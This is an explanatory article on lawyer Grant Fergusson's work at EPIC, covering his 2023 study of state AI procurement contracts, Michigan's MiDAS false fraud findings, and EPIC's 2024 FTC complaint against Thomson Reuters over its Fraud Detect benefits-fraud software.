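# Grant Fergusson: legal career and work on government AI at the Electronic Privacy Information Center

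## Education, fellowship and years at EPIC

Grant Fergusson is an American lawyer who worked on artificial intelligence, privacy and consumer protection at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit research and advocacy organisation in Washington, D.C. He was first an Equal Justice Works Fellow there and then counsel. Most of his work concerned software that state and local governments buy from private companies and use in decisions about people, such as who qualifies for unemployment insurance.

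He has since left EPIC, though older articles and reports still give his EPIC title. In February 2026, Fergusson described himself on his online profile as "Formerly Counsel @ EPIC", and by June 2026 he was no longer on EPIC's published staff list. EPIC's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists him under "Counsel" among the people who worked there in 2024. He describes himself as an antitrust and technology lawyer. Antitrust law, which covers monopolies and other restraints on competition, is closely related to his work at EPIC. In 2024 he helped address a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both antitrust and consumer protection law.

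Fergusson studied at Yale, Cambridge and Harvard Law School. His profile lists all three without degrees or years. Equal Justice Works gives its fellowships to law school graduates, so he finished law school before his fellowship, which he held by September 2023.

### What EPIC does

EPIC was founded in 1994. One of its first campaigns was a petition against the Clipper Chip, an encryption device from the National Security Agency that would have let the government decrypt private conversations. Thirty years later, EPIC had 23 staff, most of them lawyers, and its programmes covered AI and human rights, consumer privacy, government surveillance and the conduct of online platforms.

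EPIC takes no money from companies or government agencies and has no clients. It received roughly $3.04 million in 2024, including about $1.57 million in grants and contributions, with the Ford Foundation and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation among the donors, and another $1.37 million in awards. When a privacy lawsuit ends with money that cannot sensibly go to the people harmed, a judge may direct it to a non-profit that works on the same problem. EPIC has received such sums from several cases, including one over Google's Street View. Because EPIC has no clients, its lawyers choose a system or practice that worries them and challenge it in EPIC's own name, whereas legal aid lawyers represent the person who lost a benefit.

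EPIC sends records requests to public agencies to learn what they have bought and how it works. It also files complaints with regulators, mainly the FTC, which can choose whether to investigate. In 2024 EPIC asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI, the consulting firm Deloitte and the information company Thomson Reuters; Fergusson co-wrote the Thomson Reuters complaint. Occasionally EPIC sues. That year it and the National Association of Consumer Advocates sued the tenant-screening company RentGrow, alleging that its reports on prospective tenants were full of errors and that it did not check the outside data used in them. Fergusson had written about RentGrow's software in 2023, but EPIC's account of the lawsuit names no individual lawyers, so it is unknown whether he worked on the case.

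Much of EPIC's court work consists of amicus briefs, which are arguments submitted to a court by someone outside the case. When the trade group NetChoice challenged a California law on addictive social media feeds, EPIC filed the only amicus brief in the district court, and the judge cited it in finding that NetChoice had not justified a preliminary injunction.

Finally, EPIC advises legislators and the officials who turn statutes into detailed rules. In January 2025, its law fellow Kara Williams briefed a bipartisan group of more than 200 state lawmakers on algorithmic discrimination. The immediate subject was bills in Connecticut and Texas (EPIC, 2025). This work has continued since Fergusson left. According to an October 2026 entry in EPIC's *Government AI Use*, EPIC and two other groups filed comments on Colorado's draft rules for its new law on automated decision-making, and Williams,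 by then counsel, testified at the hearing.

### The fellowship

An Equal Justice Works Fellowship lets a new lawyer spend two years on a project they design with a host organisation. Equal Justice Works, a national non-profit, selects the fellows, and a law firm, company, foundation or individual donor pays for each project. For the class of 2022, it chose 84 fellows from 385 applications. They came from 45 law schools and went to 76 organisations, with funding from 81 sponsors (Equal Justice Works, 2022). The 2026 class has 60 fellows, according to Equal Justice Works' *Introducing Our 2026 Class of Fellows*.

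Most of the projects Equal Justice Works selected in 2022 involved direct help to people with legal problems. One fellow was to represent low-income immigrants in Illinois who were seeking healthcare benefits, and another was to help people in southern Mississippi clear criminal records and recover their driving privileges. Research into government software contracts is less direct, but it reaches many of the same people because the software screens applications from those who depend on public benefits.

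Fergusson very probably belonged to the 2022 class. If he had started in 2021, his fellowship would have ended in 2023, but he still had the title in June 2024. If he had started in 2023, he would have had at most a few months to produce his report on state AI contracts, which EPIC published that September and whose table of contracts alone runs to more than fifty pages. This is an inference, because the 2022 announcement describes only five of the 84 fellows, and he is not one of them.

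Fergusson's start date at EPIC is less well documented than the subject of his work there. In October 2023 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published his summary of the report *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023), with a biographical note saying that he focused on AI and automated decision-making systems in state and local government. EPIC had begun looking into the subject in 2021, so he probably took over and extended an investigation that began before he arrived. In the report's acknowledgements, Fergusson credits Virginia Eubanks, who wrote *Automating Inequality*, a book about computerised welfare systems, with inspiring the project.

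In the same acknowledgements, Fergusson gives special thanks to Equal Justice Works, the Henry Geller Memorial Fellowship and Judy Geller for support that made the report possible. Given how these fellowships work, the Geller fellowship was probably the outside sponsor of his post, though he does not say who paid his salary.

Fergusson's fellowship seems to have combined his own project with other EPIC work, as a later fellow's did. EPIC's *Kabbas Azhar* describes an Equal Justice Works Fellow, sponsored by Boston University School of Law and a family foundation, whose own project is the surveillance of public housing residents. Azhar, who had helped with Fergusson's 2023 report as a law clerk, also works on border searches, federal data practices and EPIC's court cases. Fergusson talked to the news site Axios about generative AI and privacy in March 2024 and sat on a panel about election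 propaganda at a Yale conference that April, neither of which had much to do with state contracts. He also wrote a post for EPIC, listed in Digital Government Hub's *Grant Fergusson*, on the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary federal guide to handling the risks of AI. The post began a planned comparison of the leading AI risk frameworks to find recommendations they share.

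### From fellow to counsel, and out

Fergusson's two posts can be dated only from the titles that he and others used at the time. The title page of his September 2023 report lists him as an Equal Justice Works Fellow. In January 2024 StateScoop, a news site on state government technology, called him the Equal Justice Works fellow at EPIC and an author of the Thomson Reuters complaint. EPIC's *Are States Using Unethical AI Software* (2024), dated 18 January, also lists him as a fellow. The last dated credit that gives only that title is from June 2024, when Williams (2024) listed him among five contributors to *AI Legislation Scorecard*, her guide for judging AI bills.

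On 17 September 2024, Fergusson spoke at BenCon, a conference on technology in public benefits, alongside officials from Pennsylvania and the federal health department. Digital Government Hub's write-up of the session, *Emerging Legal and Policy Trends in State and Federal AI Governance*, describes him as "Equal Justice Works fellow and counsel". He may have become counsel in the last weeks of the fellowship, or the writer may have combined an old biography with a new one. Either way, he most likely became counsel in the summer or early autumn of 2024, about when a fellowship from the 2022 class would have ended. The write-up is undated, so this estimate could be slightly off.

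That step is common at EPIC. Three of its law fellows in 2024, including Williams, were counsel by June 2026.

Fergusson left EPIC sometime between September 2024 and February 2026. The annual report doesn't narrow this range because its staff list covers all of 2024. Of the five people listed simply as counsel, only two, Suzanne Bernstein and Thomas McBrien, were still on EPIC's staff in June 2026.

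### Automated decisions, procurement and public records

Three ideas recur throughout Fergusson's writing at EPIC. The first is automated decision-making, the use of software to make, or help a person make, decisions about people. The simplest systems follow rules that people have written in advance, such as accepting or refusing an applicant by comparing their income with a fixed limit. Machine-learning systems derive their rules from large amounts of past data, and even their developers may struggle to explain a particular result.

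Experts disagree about how much of this should be called AI. Fergusson used the term for any system that automates a process or that aids or replaces human decision-making, including systems that work like flowcharts. The drawback is that his definition covers some software that many engineers would just call a program. But it suits the question he was asking, because losing benefits harms a person just as much when the program responsible is simple.

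Fergusson gives the example of someone who has just lost a job and applies for unemployment insurance. In at least nine states, including California, New York and Ohio, the application would first go through a Deloitte system called uFACTS. The system links the information the applicant gave the state to a Deloitte database, and it can verify the applicant's identity and check for signs of fraud. It then evaluates the applicant's eligibility using source code and data tables that Deloitte owns. According to Fergusson, some applicants may be rejected without any human review, though he does not estimate how many.

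An applicant who gives personal details to a state agency also ends up sharing them with a company, and sometimes with its subcontractors. In 2021 an employee of Randstad, a subcontractor of Deloitte, accessed unemployment applications in Ohio's version of uFACTS and removed fraud flags for money. She could still open individual applications after losing her job.

A state acquires a system like this through procurement. In the standard process, a government agency publishes a description of what it needs, companies submit proposals, and the agency picks one and signs a contract. Fergusson objects that agencies buy decision-making software the same way they buy elevators and printers. In his summary for the Montreal institute, he argued that current procurement rewards efficiency and savings over oversight, so a company can sell a system without reporting its limits or risks. Unlike an elevator,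 software that screens claims takes over some of the agency's judgement, and the agency may have nobody on staff who can tell whether it screens them well. Fergusson attributed the problem to a lack of resources rather than carelessness, since agencies short of money and people had real reasons to want automation and struggled to hire anyone with the expertise to build or check it in-house.

Procurement helps outsiders investigate government systems because it produces records. A company's code is private, but its contract with an agency is a government document, and people can often get it through an open records request, which is a legal demand under a freedom of information law that a public agency release documents it holds. They can ask for the contract, the company's original proposal, or the manuals and test results that came with the software. The agency has to search for these documents,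 but the law lets it withhold some material. The usual obstacle is trade secret law, which companies use, along with clauses in the contracts, to keep technical details and training data from the public. Fergusson encountered such gaps himself. On a podcast about the Thomson Reuters complaint in January 2024, he mentioned "information that we weren't receiving from the government". For the 2023 study, EPIC used both records requests and the databases in which states list their contracts.

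## The 2023 study of state AI contracts

EPIC published *Outsourced & Automated* on 14 September 2023, with Fergusson as its only named author and nine colleagues as contributors. He set out to explain how private companies came to run so much of the software behind state decisions, and what agencies could do about it. According to EPIC's announcement (2023), the study drew on two years of research.

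That research began in Washington, D.C., where EPIC's lawyers wanted to know which city agencies used AI. In June 2021, EPIC (2021) asked the Department of Human Services for contracts, requests for proposals and bids involving Liberty Healthcare, FEI Systems and any other contractor that screened people or assessed their eligibility. Within a month the department had released its contract for fraud-detection software from Pondera, which Thomson Reuters had bought in 2020. The investigation lasted 14 months and identified 29 automated tools, which EPIC (2022) described in *Screened & Scored in the District of Columbia*. The lawyers had expected far fewer and decided to look at the states as well.

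Fergusson probably did not write the D.C. study. EPIC's announcement names no authors, and Digital Government Hub, an online library on government technology, lists the study under both Enid Zhou, an EPIC lawyer, and Virginia Eubanks, whose book inspired Fergusson's project. He likely started his fellowship in 2022, when the study was nearly done.

### How EPIC found the contracts

EPIC looked for agencies already reported to use AI by searching news stories, court filings and contract databases. It concentrated on criminal justice, employment, health, housing and welfare. Most requests named a particular system or company. EPIC also asked for documents that might show how the software worked in practice, such as validation studies (tests of whether a tool predicts what it is meant to predict), data-sharing agreements and internal policies.

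The requests went to agencies in 27 states and D.C. Of the 47 agencies in Fergusson's appendix, 21 produced no relevant documents. One of them was Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, whose fraud software became his main cautionary example. To fill the gaps, EPIC searched contract databases in all 50 states, interviewed agency employees and wrote to legal aid organisations. Fergusson doesn't say how many employees EPIC interviewed.

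This produced 621 contracts, but many of them are the same offer listed repeatedly. Fewer than 30 of the nearly 600 rows in the printed table record anything other than a cooperative purchasing agreement, a contract negotiated once that other states can use without running their own competition. Wyoming's entire entry, for example, is nine products that also appear under most other states. The table also lists some contracts twice under the same state, including Arizona's largest and a Georgia contract for criminal risk assessment, which appears once as a competitive purchase and once as a single-source one.

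### What the $720 million means

The contracts have an estimated total value of $720,009,232.96. Fergusson writes at one point that state agencies "paid" this sum, which is misleading. Many contracts gave only hourly or per-service rates, or had no public final price. According to his last endnote, EPIC therefore assumed that every participating state used every listed service at least once. A state that joined a cooperative agreement but never bought anything under it still adds to the total. EPIC's *Outsourced & Automated* (2023), the web page for the study, more accurately calls the sum "total possible market reach".

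This matters much more for some companies than for others. Five of them make up about 90% of the total:

| Company | What the estimate covers | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Five individual state contracts, plus one product counted for 13 jurisdictions | $193.1 million |
| Optum | Medicaid management systems in North Carolina and Montana | $149.7 million |
| Accenture | Maintenance of Arizona's benefits system | $121.3 million |
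| Aisera | One chatbot offer, apparently counted for 40 states | about $94.9 million |
| Fast Enterprises | Michigan's unemployment system | $88.9 million |

Aisera's fourth-place ranking is the least well supported. Fergusson gives no total for the company, and the ranking makes sense only if EPIC multiplied a $2.37 million price list by the 40 states that could use it. The study does not show that 40 states bought Aisera's chatbots.

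The Deloitte figure is much better supported. In his summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Fergusson estimated that the company received $193 million across 16 state contracts. The printed table lists 18 Deloitte rows, which add up to the same amount. About $175.5 million of it comes from five individually priced contracts with Illinois, Michigan, Ohio and Virginia. These are still contract values rather than records of payment, but they describe actual purchases.

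Eleven large contracts account for more than three quarters of the $720 million. The number 621 is therefore a poor guide to where the money was, though it gives a fair idea of how widely companies offered this software to states.

### Why agencies buy, and what can go wrong

Fergusson groups the dangers of these systems under privacy, accuracy and accountability. People who need benefits lose privacy because they can't realistically refuse to hand over their data. He calls this loss of control an "autonomy harm", a term from the law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove. Companies may then add information the applicant never gave the government. RentGrow, which screened tenants for D.C.'s housing authority, bought data on people's social media profiles and online behaviour.

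On accuracy, Fergusson argues that software treats people as typical of a group. A caseworker may notice what is unusual about someone, while a system trained on past cases applies the general pattern. One of his examples is COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. He cites a 2016 ProPublica investigation that found only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit violent crimes went on to do so.

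The accountability argument is the most original part, and it builds on work by Citron and another law professor, Ryan Calo. Legislatures give agencies broad powers because agencies are supposed to have expertise and use judgement. That justification gets weaker if an agency passes its decisions to software it can't explain. The public also loses the usual checks, such as a hearing or a written record of reasons. Eric Loomis challenged Wisconsin's use of COMPAS in his sentencing, partly over how it treated gender. The federal government urged the Supreme Court not to hear the case, giving as one reason that "it is unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender". The Court declined to hear it.

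Agencies accepted all this partly because they were short of money and staff and faced political pressure. Politicians in some states wanted to privatise, and companies lobbied agencies and legislatures with promises of savings. During the pandemic, states also had to pay a new kind of unemployment benefit almost immediately. Deloitte had the first system for administering it, and emergency rules let states skip the bidding. Citing a Forbes investigation, Fergusson writes that Deloitte made over $410 million this way from at least eight states.

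Cooperative purchasing is a less visible way to avoid competition. One "lead state" negotiates a master agreement covering a portfolio of products, and other states sign on. In the agreements Fergusson studied, the lead state was usually Utah, working through NASPO ValuePoint, the contracting arm of an association of state procurement officials. The AI products were often listed under vague labels such as "software as a service", alongside ordinary file storage and cloud hosting. An agency could therefore get a fraud detection tool without publishing a description of what it needed, comparing bids or negotiating its own terms.

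Fergusson describes one procurement process, after which other states can join the agreement without running their own. This supports a narrower claim than his statement that these purchases happen without competitive bidding. The states that join later still lose something, because a master agreement written for dozens of states is unlikely to include much detail about how one agency's fraud flags should work. He also concedes that open bidding favours large companies, which can afford to write better proposals and have more data to train their systems.

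### Michigan's unemployment system

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) best shows how the problem develops from purchase to decision. Michigan contracted with Fast Enterprises in 2011 for a new unemployment system that would also look for fraud, and it was in place by 2013. Fergusson gives its price as $47 million in the text and $88.9 million in his table. He doesn't explain the gap, though amendments often add years and money to such contracts.

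MiDAS would automatically flag workers for fraud if they left one field of their unemployment application blank. It could also flag them because it wrongly used their entire income instead of individual paychecks. Workers who disputed the finding received a questionnaire already filled in with answers that would get them flagged again. MiDAS falsely accused more than 40,000 people in this way.

The contract let Michigan audit Fast Enterprises' data privacy and information security programme, on site and at the state's expense. But an auditor checking whether the company stored data safely had no reason to check whether the fraud findings were true.

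About three years after the system launched in 2013, Michigan agreed in a legal settlement to stop relying on its automated findings. In 2022 the state chose Deloitte's uFACTS as a replacement. Fergusson again gives two different costs, $78 million in his case study and about $59.6 million in his table. The new contract has a more useful inspection clause, which requires Deloitte to deposit its source code with an independent holder. If the state asks and pays, the holder can compare that code with the software in use.

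Fergusson's table lists both Michigan contracts as competitively bid, so the worst failure in the study didn't come from an emergency exemption or a cooperative agreement. This suggests that a contract's contents matter more than how many companies bid for it, though it doesn't refute his criticism of those two routes.

### What the four recommendations would change

The first recommendation is to audit these systems before purchase and throughout their use. Companies would have to describe a system's limits when they bid, and later tests would check the system's results. In Michigan, a tester could have submitted honest applications with blank fields, which would probably have exposed the worst error quickly. But Fergusson notes that audits achieve little unless someone has the power to act on them. He wants a ban on a few uses, such as software that claims to read emotions.

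His second recommendation is to put protective terms into the contracts, preferably by law, since agencies often lack the expertise to bargain for them. He suggests limits on what companies do with personal data, duties to report how a system works, human review of decisions, and a way for the agency to eventually take over the software. With human review, a Michigan employee would have looked at the blank field before anyone accused the applicant. It is uncertain how much this would help. Fergusson warns that judges hearing these disputes often defer to the software because it seems more objective than a caseworker, and a tired reviewer might do the same. A right to take over the software might also have let Michigan repair MiDAS without paying for a second system.

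Third, Fergusson wants agencies to disclose more and people to have ways to challenge decisions. Under his proposals, a Michigan applicant would have received a notice explaining why the system flagged her and a real chance to respond. He also proposes a private right of action, which would let a harmed person sue under a law instead of waiting for an official to enforce it. Agencies could do something similar without new legislation by writing contracts that give the people affected enforceable rights.

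An Arkansas case shows why the notice matters. In 2019 three disabled residents lost some or all of their home-care benefits after the state began using an automated assessment, although their health had not improved. Because they had trouble getting information about the tool, they argued that the state had cut their benefits without proper notice or a hearing, rather than that the tool's results were wrong. They won and later received a $500,000 settlement.

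The fourth recommendation is to use people instead of AI when an agency can't control the risks. For Michigan, this would have meant staff deciding fraud cases until somebody had shown that the software worked. This is the most expensive option, and Fergusson doesn't estimate the cost of hiring those staff. As evidence that states can manage without private AI, he points to Oregon, which has run its long-term care services on its own digital systems since 1995. But Oregon's software might well count as AI under his broad definition, which covers any system that automates a process. The example shows instead that a state can build its own tools and keep control of them.

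### How strong the evidence is

Michigan's experience supports Fergusson's broad definition of AI. The errors he describes there are mistakes in simple rules, and a study limited to machine learning might have left them out. But the same definition makes the count of 621 harder to interpret, because it also covers document-reading software, help-desk chatbots and a $9,500 COVID-19 alert app in North Dakota. Few of those decide anything about anyone's benefits, so not all 621 involve a company making government decisions.

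The sample also misses a lot. Fergusson names California and New York among the states using uFACTS, yet his table has no uFACTS contract for either. The $410 million he cites for Deloitte's pandemic work is more than twice the table's total for the company. So the $720 million overstates what states spent on some products but omits large purchases of others. Fergusson acknowledges the gaps, writing in the Montreal summary that the study "only scrapes the surface". The study is a reasonable basis for saying that these systems are widespread, but not for comparing states or estimating the whole market.

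The bigger limit, in my reading of the evidence, is that a contract doesn't show how well a system performs.

The contracts show prices, duties and what an agency may inspect. Under D.C.'s agreement, for example, RentGrow charged up to $27 per tenant report with no overall cap, so the contract didn't show how much the city would spend in total. But the evidence of actual harm in Michigan, Arkansas and Wisconsin came from lawsuits and journalists, and Fergusson has no error rate for most of the 621 contracts.

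He also has no comparable figures for human caseworkers, who make mistakes and have biases too. Without those figures, the study can show that some automated systems failed badly, but not that automation in general does worse than the staff it replaces.

In its proposal to D.C., Pondera called its fraud software a "force multiplier" that would help a small staff facing constant new referrals find the most serious cases. Companies also defend their secrecy, arguing that fraudsters would exploit any published details. Both arguments have some merit. Fraud during the pandemic was a real problem, and Forbes reported that states using Deloitte's systems still lost billions to it, though those losses are also a reason to doubt how well the systems worked. The risk of helping fraudsters can't justify withholding details from the agency itself, or refusing to tell an applicant why she lost her benefits.

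In May 2024, *Algorithmic Accountability*, a Washington Lawyer article on what happens when automated systems make mistakes, brought the D.C. findings to a wider legal audience. EPIC put the state contracts online in a searchable table and promised periodic updates. The table included several contracts for Thomson Reuters's Fraud Detect, the successor to Pondera's software. Fergusson co-wrote the complaint about Fraud Detect a few months later.

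## The 2024 complaint against Thomson Reuters

In January 2024 EPIC asked the FTC to investigate Thomson Reuters over Fraud Detect, software that government agencies use to look for fraud in unemployment insurance, food benefits and similar programmes. John Davisson, EPIC's director of litigation, signed the *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (EPIC, 2024) with senior counsel Ben Winters and Fergusson, who was then a fellow. The complaint is dated 3 January, but StateScoop's *Automated public-benefit fraud detection used by states subject of new FTC complaint* gives the filing date as Tuesday, 2 January, and the announcement EPIC (2024) published on 5 January gives it as "yesterday", 4 January.

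The complaint doesn't show which of the three wrote which parts, but its contract figures come from Fergusson's 2023 study. It also cites an article on private companies in welfare programmes that he published with EPIC in January 2023.

Anyone can file such a complaint. The FTC can choose whether to investigate, so filing this one did not start a case against Thomson Reuters or require the company to reply.

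### From FraudCaster to Fraud Detect

The software began as FraudCaster, made by the California company Pondera Solutions. Iowa's unemployment agency signed a contract for it in 2014. By 2018 Pondera was working with 30 agencies in eight states, according to EPIC's *Screening and Scoring Spotlight*. Thomson Reuters announced its purchase of Pondera on 19 March 2020, as the pandemic was overwhelming benefit agencies. It then connected FraudCaster to CLEAR, its database of billions of records about people and businesses.

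Thomson Reuters has since sold the software as both ID Risk Analytics and Fraud Detect. EPIC treats all these names as one product because they appear to refer to the same underlying system. EPIC infers this from contracts and marketing pages, as the company keeps the code secret.

The number of states using Fraud Detect is much less certain than the news coverage suggested. EPIC's complaint says Thomson Reuters "provides" it to agencies in at least 42 states, and StateScoop reported that 42 states use it. EPIC's announcement says only that the company "has offered" it in 42 states. "Offered" is safer because many of the 42 come from cooperative purchasing agreements, which don't show that a state bought anything. The complaint names Illinois, Indiana, Iowa and Nevada, plus D.C., as places where the company runs the system for benefit agencies, and discusses California's use separately.

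EPIC's figure for the potential value of the contracts, $30,861,374, also calls for caution, because EPIC describes it as "at least" in one paragraph and "up to" in another. A single agency could pay far less. Pondera Solutions' *SNAP Case Management and Program Integrity System* (2020), its offer to D.C., priced the first year of FraudCaster at $165,000.

### How the software flags a household

The D.C. records show most clearly how the software works. They cover SNAP, the federal food benefit programme, whose recipients spend their benefits with a payment card.

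The agency supplies its own data on recipients and shops, and Pondera recommended starting with three years of it. The software combines this data with CLEAR, which draws on more than 60 sources and includes addresses, criminal records, deaths, known associates and social media. In its offer, Pondera described using past programme data to train both fixed rules and prediction models.

The software then checks the combined data for suspicious signs and produces an alert whenever it finds one. Pondera Solutions' *FraudCaster Master Design Document* (2022) lists 23 planned alerts, 17 about recipients and six about shops. Each belongs to one of five tiers. These are some of the alerts about recipients:

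| What sets off the alert | Tier |
|---|---|
| A purchase after the recipient's date of death | 1: Potential for Fraud/Risk |
| Using the card only out of state for the last 60 days | 2: Highly Suspect |
| Travelling at least 25 miles and spending $100 or more at a big-box store | 3: Needs Review |
| Spending under $5, then $100 or more at the same place | 3: Needs Review |
| Checking the card balance 12 or more times in a year | 3: Needs Review |
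| Changing the card's mailing address twice or more in a year | 3: Needs Review |

A purchase by a dead person is good evidence that something is wrong, but most of the other signs have ordinary explanations. Someone who checks their balance once a month would meet the threshold. D.C. is small and borders Maryland and Virginia, so a resident could easily do all their shopping in those states for two months.

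Investigators look for long trips because they can be a sign of trafficking, the sale of food benefits for cash, sometimes with a shop's help. A family that drives to a warehouse store for a big monthly shop would look the same. Such alerts can be common. *FDaaS Implementation Summary* (2022), which EPIC obtained from the state of Nevada, counts 350,087 alerts in food benefit data from January 2011 to March 2016. Over two thirds of them (239,848) were for trips of 10 miles or more. D.C.'s 25-mile threshold and minimum purchase would presumably flag fewer people.

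Next, the software turns the alerts into a risk score from 0 to 100, based on their number, variety and seriousness. The score applies to the whole household, so one person's shopping can raise it for everyone. Investigators see a ranked list of households, decide which to pursue, and can clear a household to remove it from the list. Pondera planned to use the results of investigations to adjust the scoring. That could reduce false alarms, but the results would provide little information about fraud in households that nobody investigated.

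In the D.C. design, an alert gives the agency a lead, and the agency decides what happens to the recipient. The design does not cut off benefits automatically. The complaint makes this unclear when it refers to "fraud determinations" made by Thomson Reuters.

### California's 1.1 million flagged claims

EPIC's main evidence of error comes from California. In December 2020 the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) had nearly 10 million pandemic unemployment claims checked for signs of fraud. The check flagged 1.1 million, and EDD stopped payments on all of them. About 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate.

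The complaint takes these figures from the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature, and from a newspaper article about the office's findings. The office repeated them in August 2022 in *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), which mentions only an unnamed "fraud consultant". The San Diego broadcaster KPBS (2022) reported that the software belonged to a Thomson Reuters subsidiary. EDD's records also show that it started using Thomson Reuters's tool that month, so the link to Pondera is well supported.

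Of the 1.1 million flagged claims, 600,000 (54.5%) were legitimate. These made up about 6% of all the claims checked. EPIC also wrongly calls 46% the software's "accuracy rate". The figure is better read as the largest share of flags that could have been right. Accuracy would have to include the 8.9 million claims that the software didn't flag, and nobody has published how many of those were fraudulent.

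Even that may be generous, because failing to confirm their identity doesn't prove that the other 500,000 or so claimants were fraudsters. The Legislative Analyst's Office, discussing EDD's wider fraud estimates, noted that many people with valid claims had already used up their benefits and had little reason to respond. Others may have given up after failing to get their documents through.

The number of suspended claims is also somewhat uncertain. *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2021), written weeks after the suspensions, gives 1.4 million, which would make the legitimate share about 43%. The later report, prepared with more time to check the number, uses 1.1 million, so 54.5% remains the better estimate.

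EDD decided how to respond to the software's false flags. It suspended payments without warning and did not begin sending notices until 6 January 2021. Claimants then had to prove their identity through an outside service, which took several weeks. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought EDD should have given people 30 days to verify their identity before stopping their payments. That would have spared many wrongly flagged claimants weeks without income.

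EDD made similar mistakes without Pondera's help. During the pandemic, it disqualified 3.4 million claims because people hadn't responded to requests for information, while it couldn't process its mail. Workers who appealed won 78% of the time.

A flag that is wrong slightly more than half the time can still help an investigator choose which files to open first, but it is a very poor reason to stop someone's payments. This doesn't excuse Thomson Reuters, since an agency can only use flags sensibly if it knows how often they are wrong. D.C.'s human services department told EPIC it had no documents on accuracy testing, and Illinois withheld several documents as "proprietary and confidential".

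The complaint's Iowa example is weaker evidence against the software. The state approved a fired factory worker's unemployment claim in 2018, then reversed its decision after his employer objected. It used FraudCaster to start recovering the money, and the worker was flagged for fraud. He appealed and eventually won. The agency made the original error in deciding his eligibility, but Pondera's contract made things worse by treating improper payments as fraud even without other signs of it.

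### The legal argument

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A deceptive practice is a statement, omission or other conduct likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important.

EPIC addresses each part of the unfairness test. It identifies the injury as the loss of benefits, or a demand to repay them, after a false alert. It argues that claimants can't avoid this injury because they usually don't know the software exists and can't refuse its use without giving up the benefit. As for the software's benefits to consumers, EPIC argues that people who aren't flagged gain nothing they wouldn't have had anyway.

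That last step is the easiest to dispute, because catching fraud saves public money and may make a programme easier to fund. EPIC answers that the contracts probably cost more than they save, but it has no figure for the savings.

Thomson Reuters could also object that agencies, not the company, cut off people's benefits. EPIC answers with the doctrine that a company breaks section 5 by giving others the "means and instrumentalities" to commit an unfair or deceptive practice. On this theory, Thomson Reuters sold agencies a faulty tool, urged them to rely on it and withheld the information they needed to judge its results. The argument fits California fairly well, provided EDD did lack that information.

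The deception argument is weaker. EPIC cites sales language, such as Pondera's claim to be a "force multiplier", and the company's silence about error rates and limits. But EPIC doesn't identify a specific false statement about accuracy, and a vague phrase like "force multiplier" is hard to prove false.

EPIC also relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates companies that compile information about people for decisions on credit, jobs and certain government benefits. These companies must follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, leave out most negative information older than seven years and reinvestigate when someone disputes a record. EPIC found no process for disputes or corrections in any of the Fraud Detect contracts it had. Thomson Reuters says on its website that customers may not use Fraud Detect's data to establish eligibility for government benefits, but it markets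 the software on the same page to agencies that run those benefits.

The contradiction is awkward for the company, but the Act may not cover every programme. According to the complaint's summary, the Act covers benefits for which the law requires an agency to consider an applicant's "financial responsibility or status". Food benefits seem to qualify because they depend on income. Unemployment insurance, the programme behind EPIC's strongest error figures, may not, because it depends mainly on a person's work history and why they lost the job.

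The complaint also invokes four sets of AI standards: the OECD's 2019 AI principles, the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, NIST's risk framework and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. They call for measures including testing, monitoring, explanations and human alternatives. None directly binds a company selling software to a state. EPIC cites them because the FTC may consider "established public policies" when deciding whether something is unfair, although the statute doesn't let such policies be the main basis for the decision. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which weakened this part of the case.

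EPIC asked for far more than a fine or a warning. It wanted the FTC to make Thomson Reuters:

- notify people harmed by incorrect alerts, and explain in writing the exact basis for any fraud finding
- test the software for errors and bias, and pay for independent audits
- delete data, models or algorithms that came from unlawfully used data or posed too great a risk of harm.

These demands were modeled on the FTC's case against the drugstore chain Rite Aid, announced in December 2023. The FTC barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters after the company had used it without reasonable safeguards. The complaint quotes the FTC's wording on false positives and substitutes fraud alerts. An order against Thomson Reuters would have gone further, because Rite Aid used the technology on its own customers, whereas Thomson Reuters sells software to governments that make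 the final decisions.

### Fergusson's account and the company's response

Fergusson explained the complaint in StateScoop's *Nonprofit behind FTC complaint about automated fraud-detection software*. He said people give their data to the government expecting it to use the data properly, and don't expect a private company to examine their social media as well. He described contracts that the companies often wrote themselves and that contained little or nothing about how the algorithms worked, which was part of the reason the investigation took three years.

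His main technical criticism, which he repeated on StateScoop's podcast, was that the tools used "data and analytics that didn't make sense for fraud detection". He gave social media profiles and the distance people travel for groceries as examples. Distance is a weak sign of fraud, but it has some relevance when an investigator is looking for trafficking. The D.C. records support a narrower claim about social media. CLEAR contains social media data, and the plan gave two D.C. users permission to search it, but none of the 23 alerts mentions it. Social media data could still have affected the risk score, which also used unspecified "other analytics and patterns".

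Fergusson's argument about oversight was stronger. He argued that these systems take control away from agencies without giving them enough knowledge to supervise the results, and that adding more data without checking its quality passes on its errors and biases. He hoped the complaint would lead to an outcome like Rite Aid's, and called it "the next step in that long, slow march toward responsible AI".

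Neither StateScoop article quotes a reply from Thomson Reuters, and there is no known public response to the complaint. The closest thing to a defence is earlier remarks by Jon Coss, who ran Pondera and became a Thomson Reuters vice president. According to the complaint, he defended secrecy on the usual ground that it thwarts fraudsters. EPIC also reports that he believed 75% of applications to federal programmes in some states were "very likely fraud". If he was right, a good system should flag applications frequently. California's experience suggests otherwise, at least for the claims flagged there.

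### What happened afterwards

There is no public sign that the FTC acted on the complaint. EPIC's page announcing it still listed no outcome in August 2026. This is only modest evidence of inaction, because EPIC may not have updated the page and FTC investigations are usually confidential. However, an order like the one against Rite Aid would have been public, and EPIC would have had good reason to announce it.

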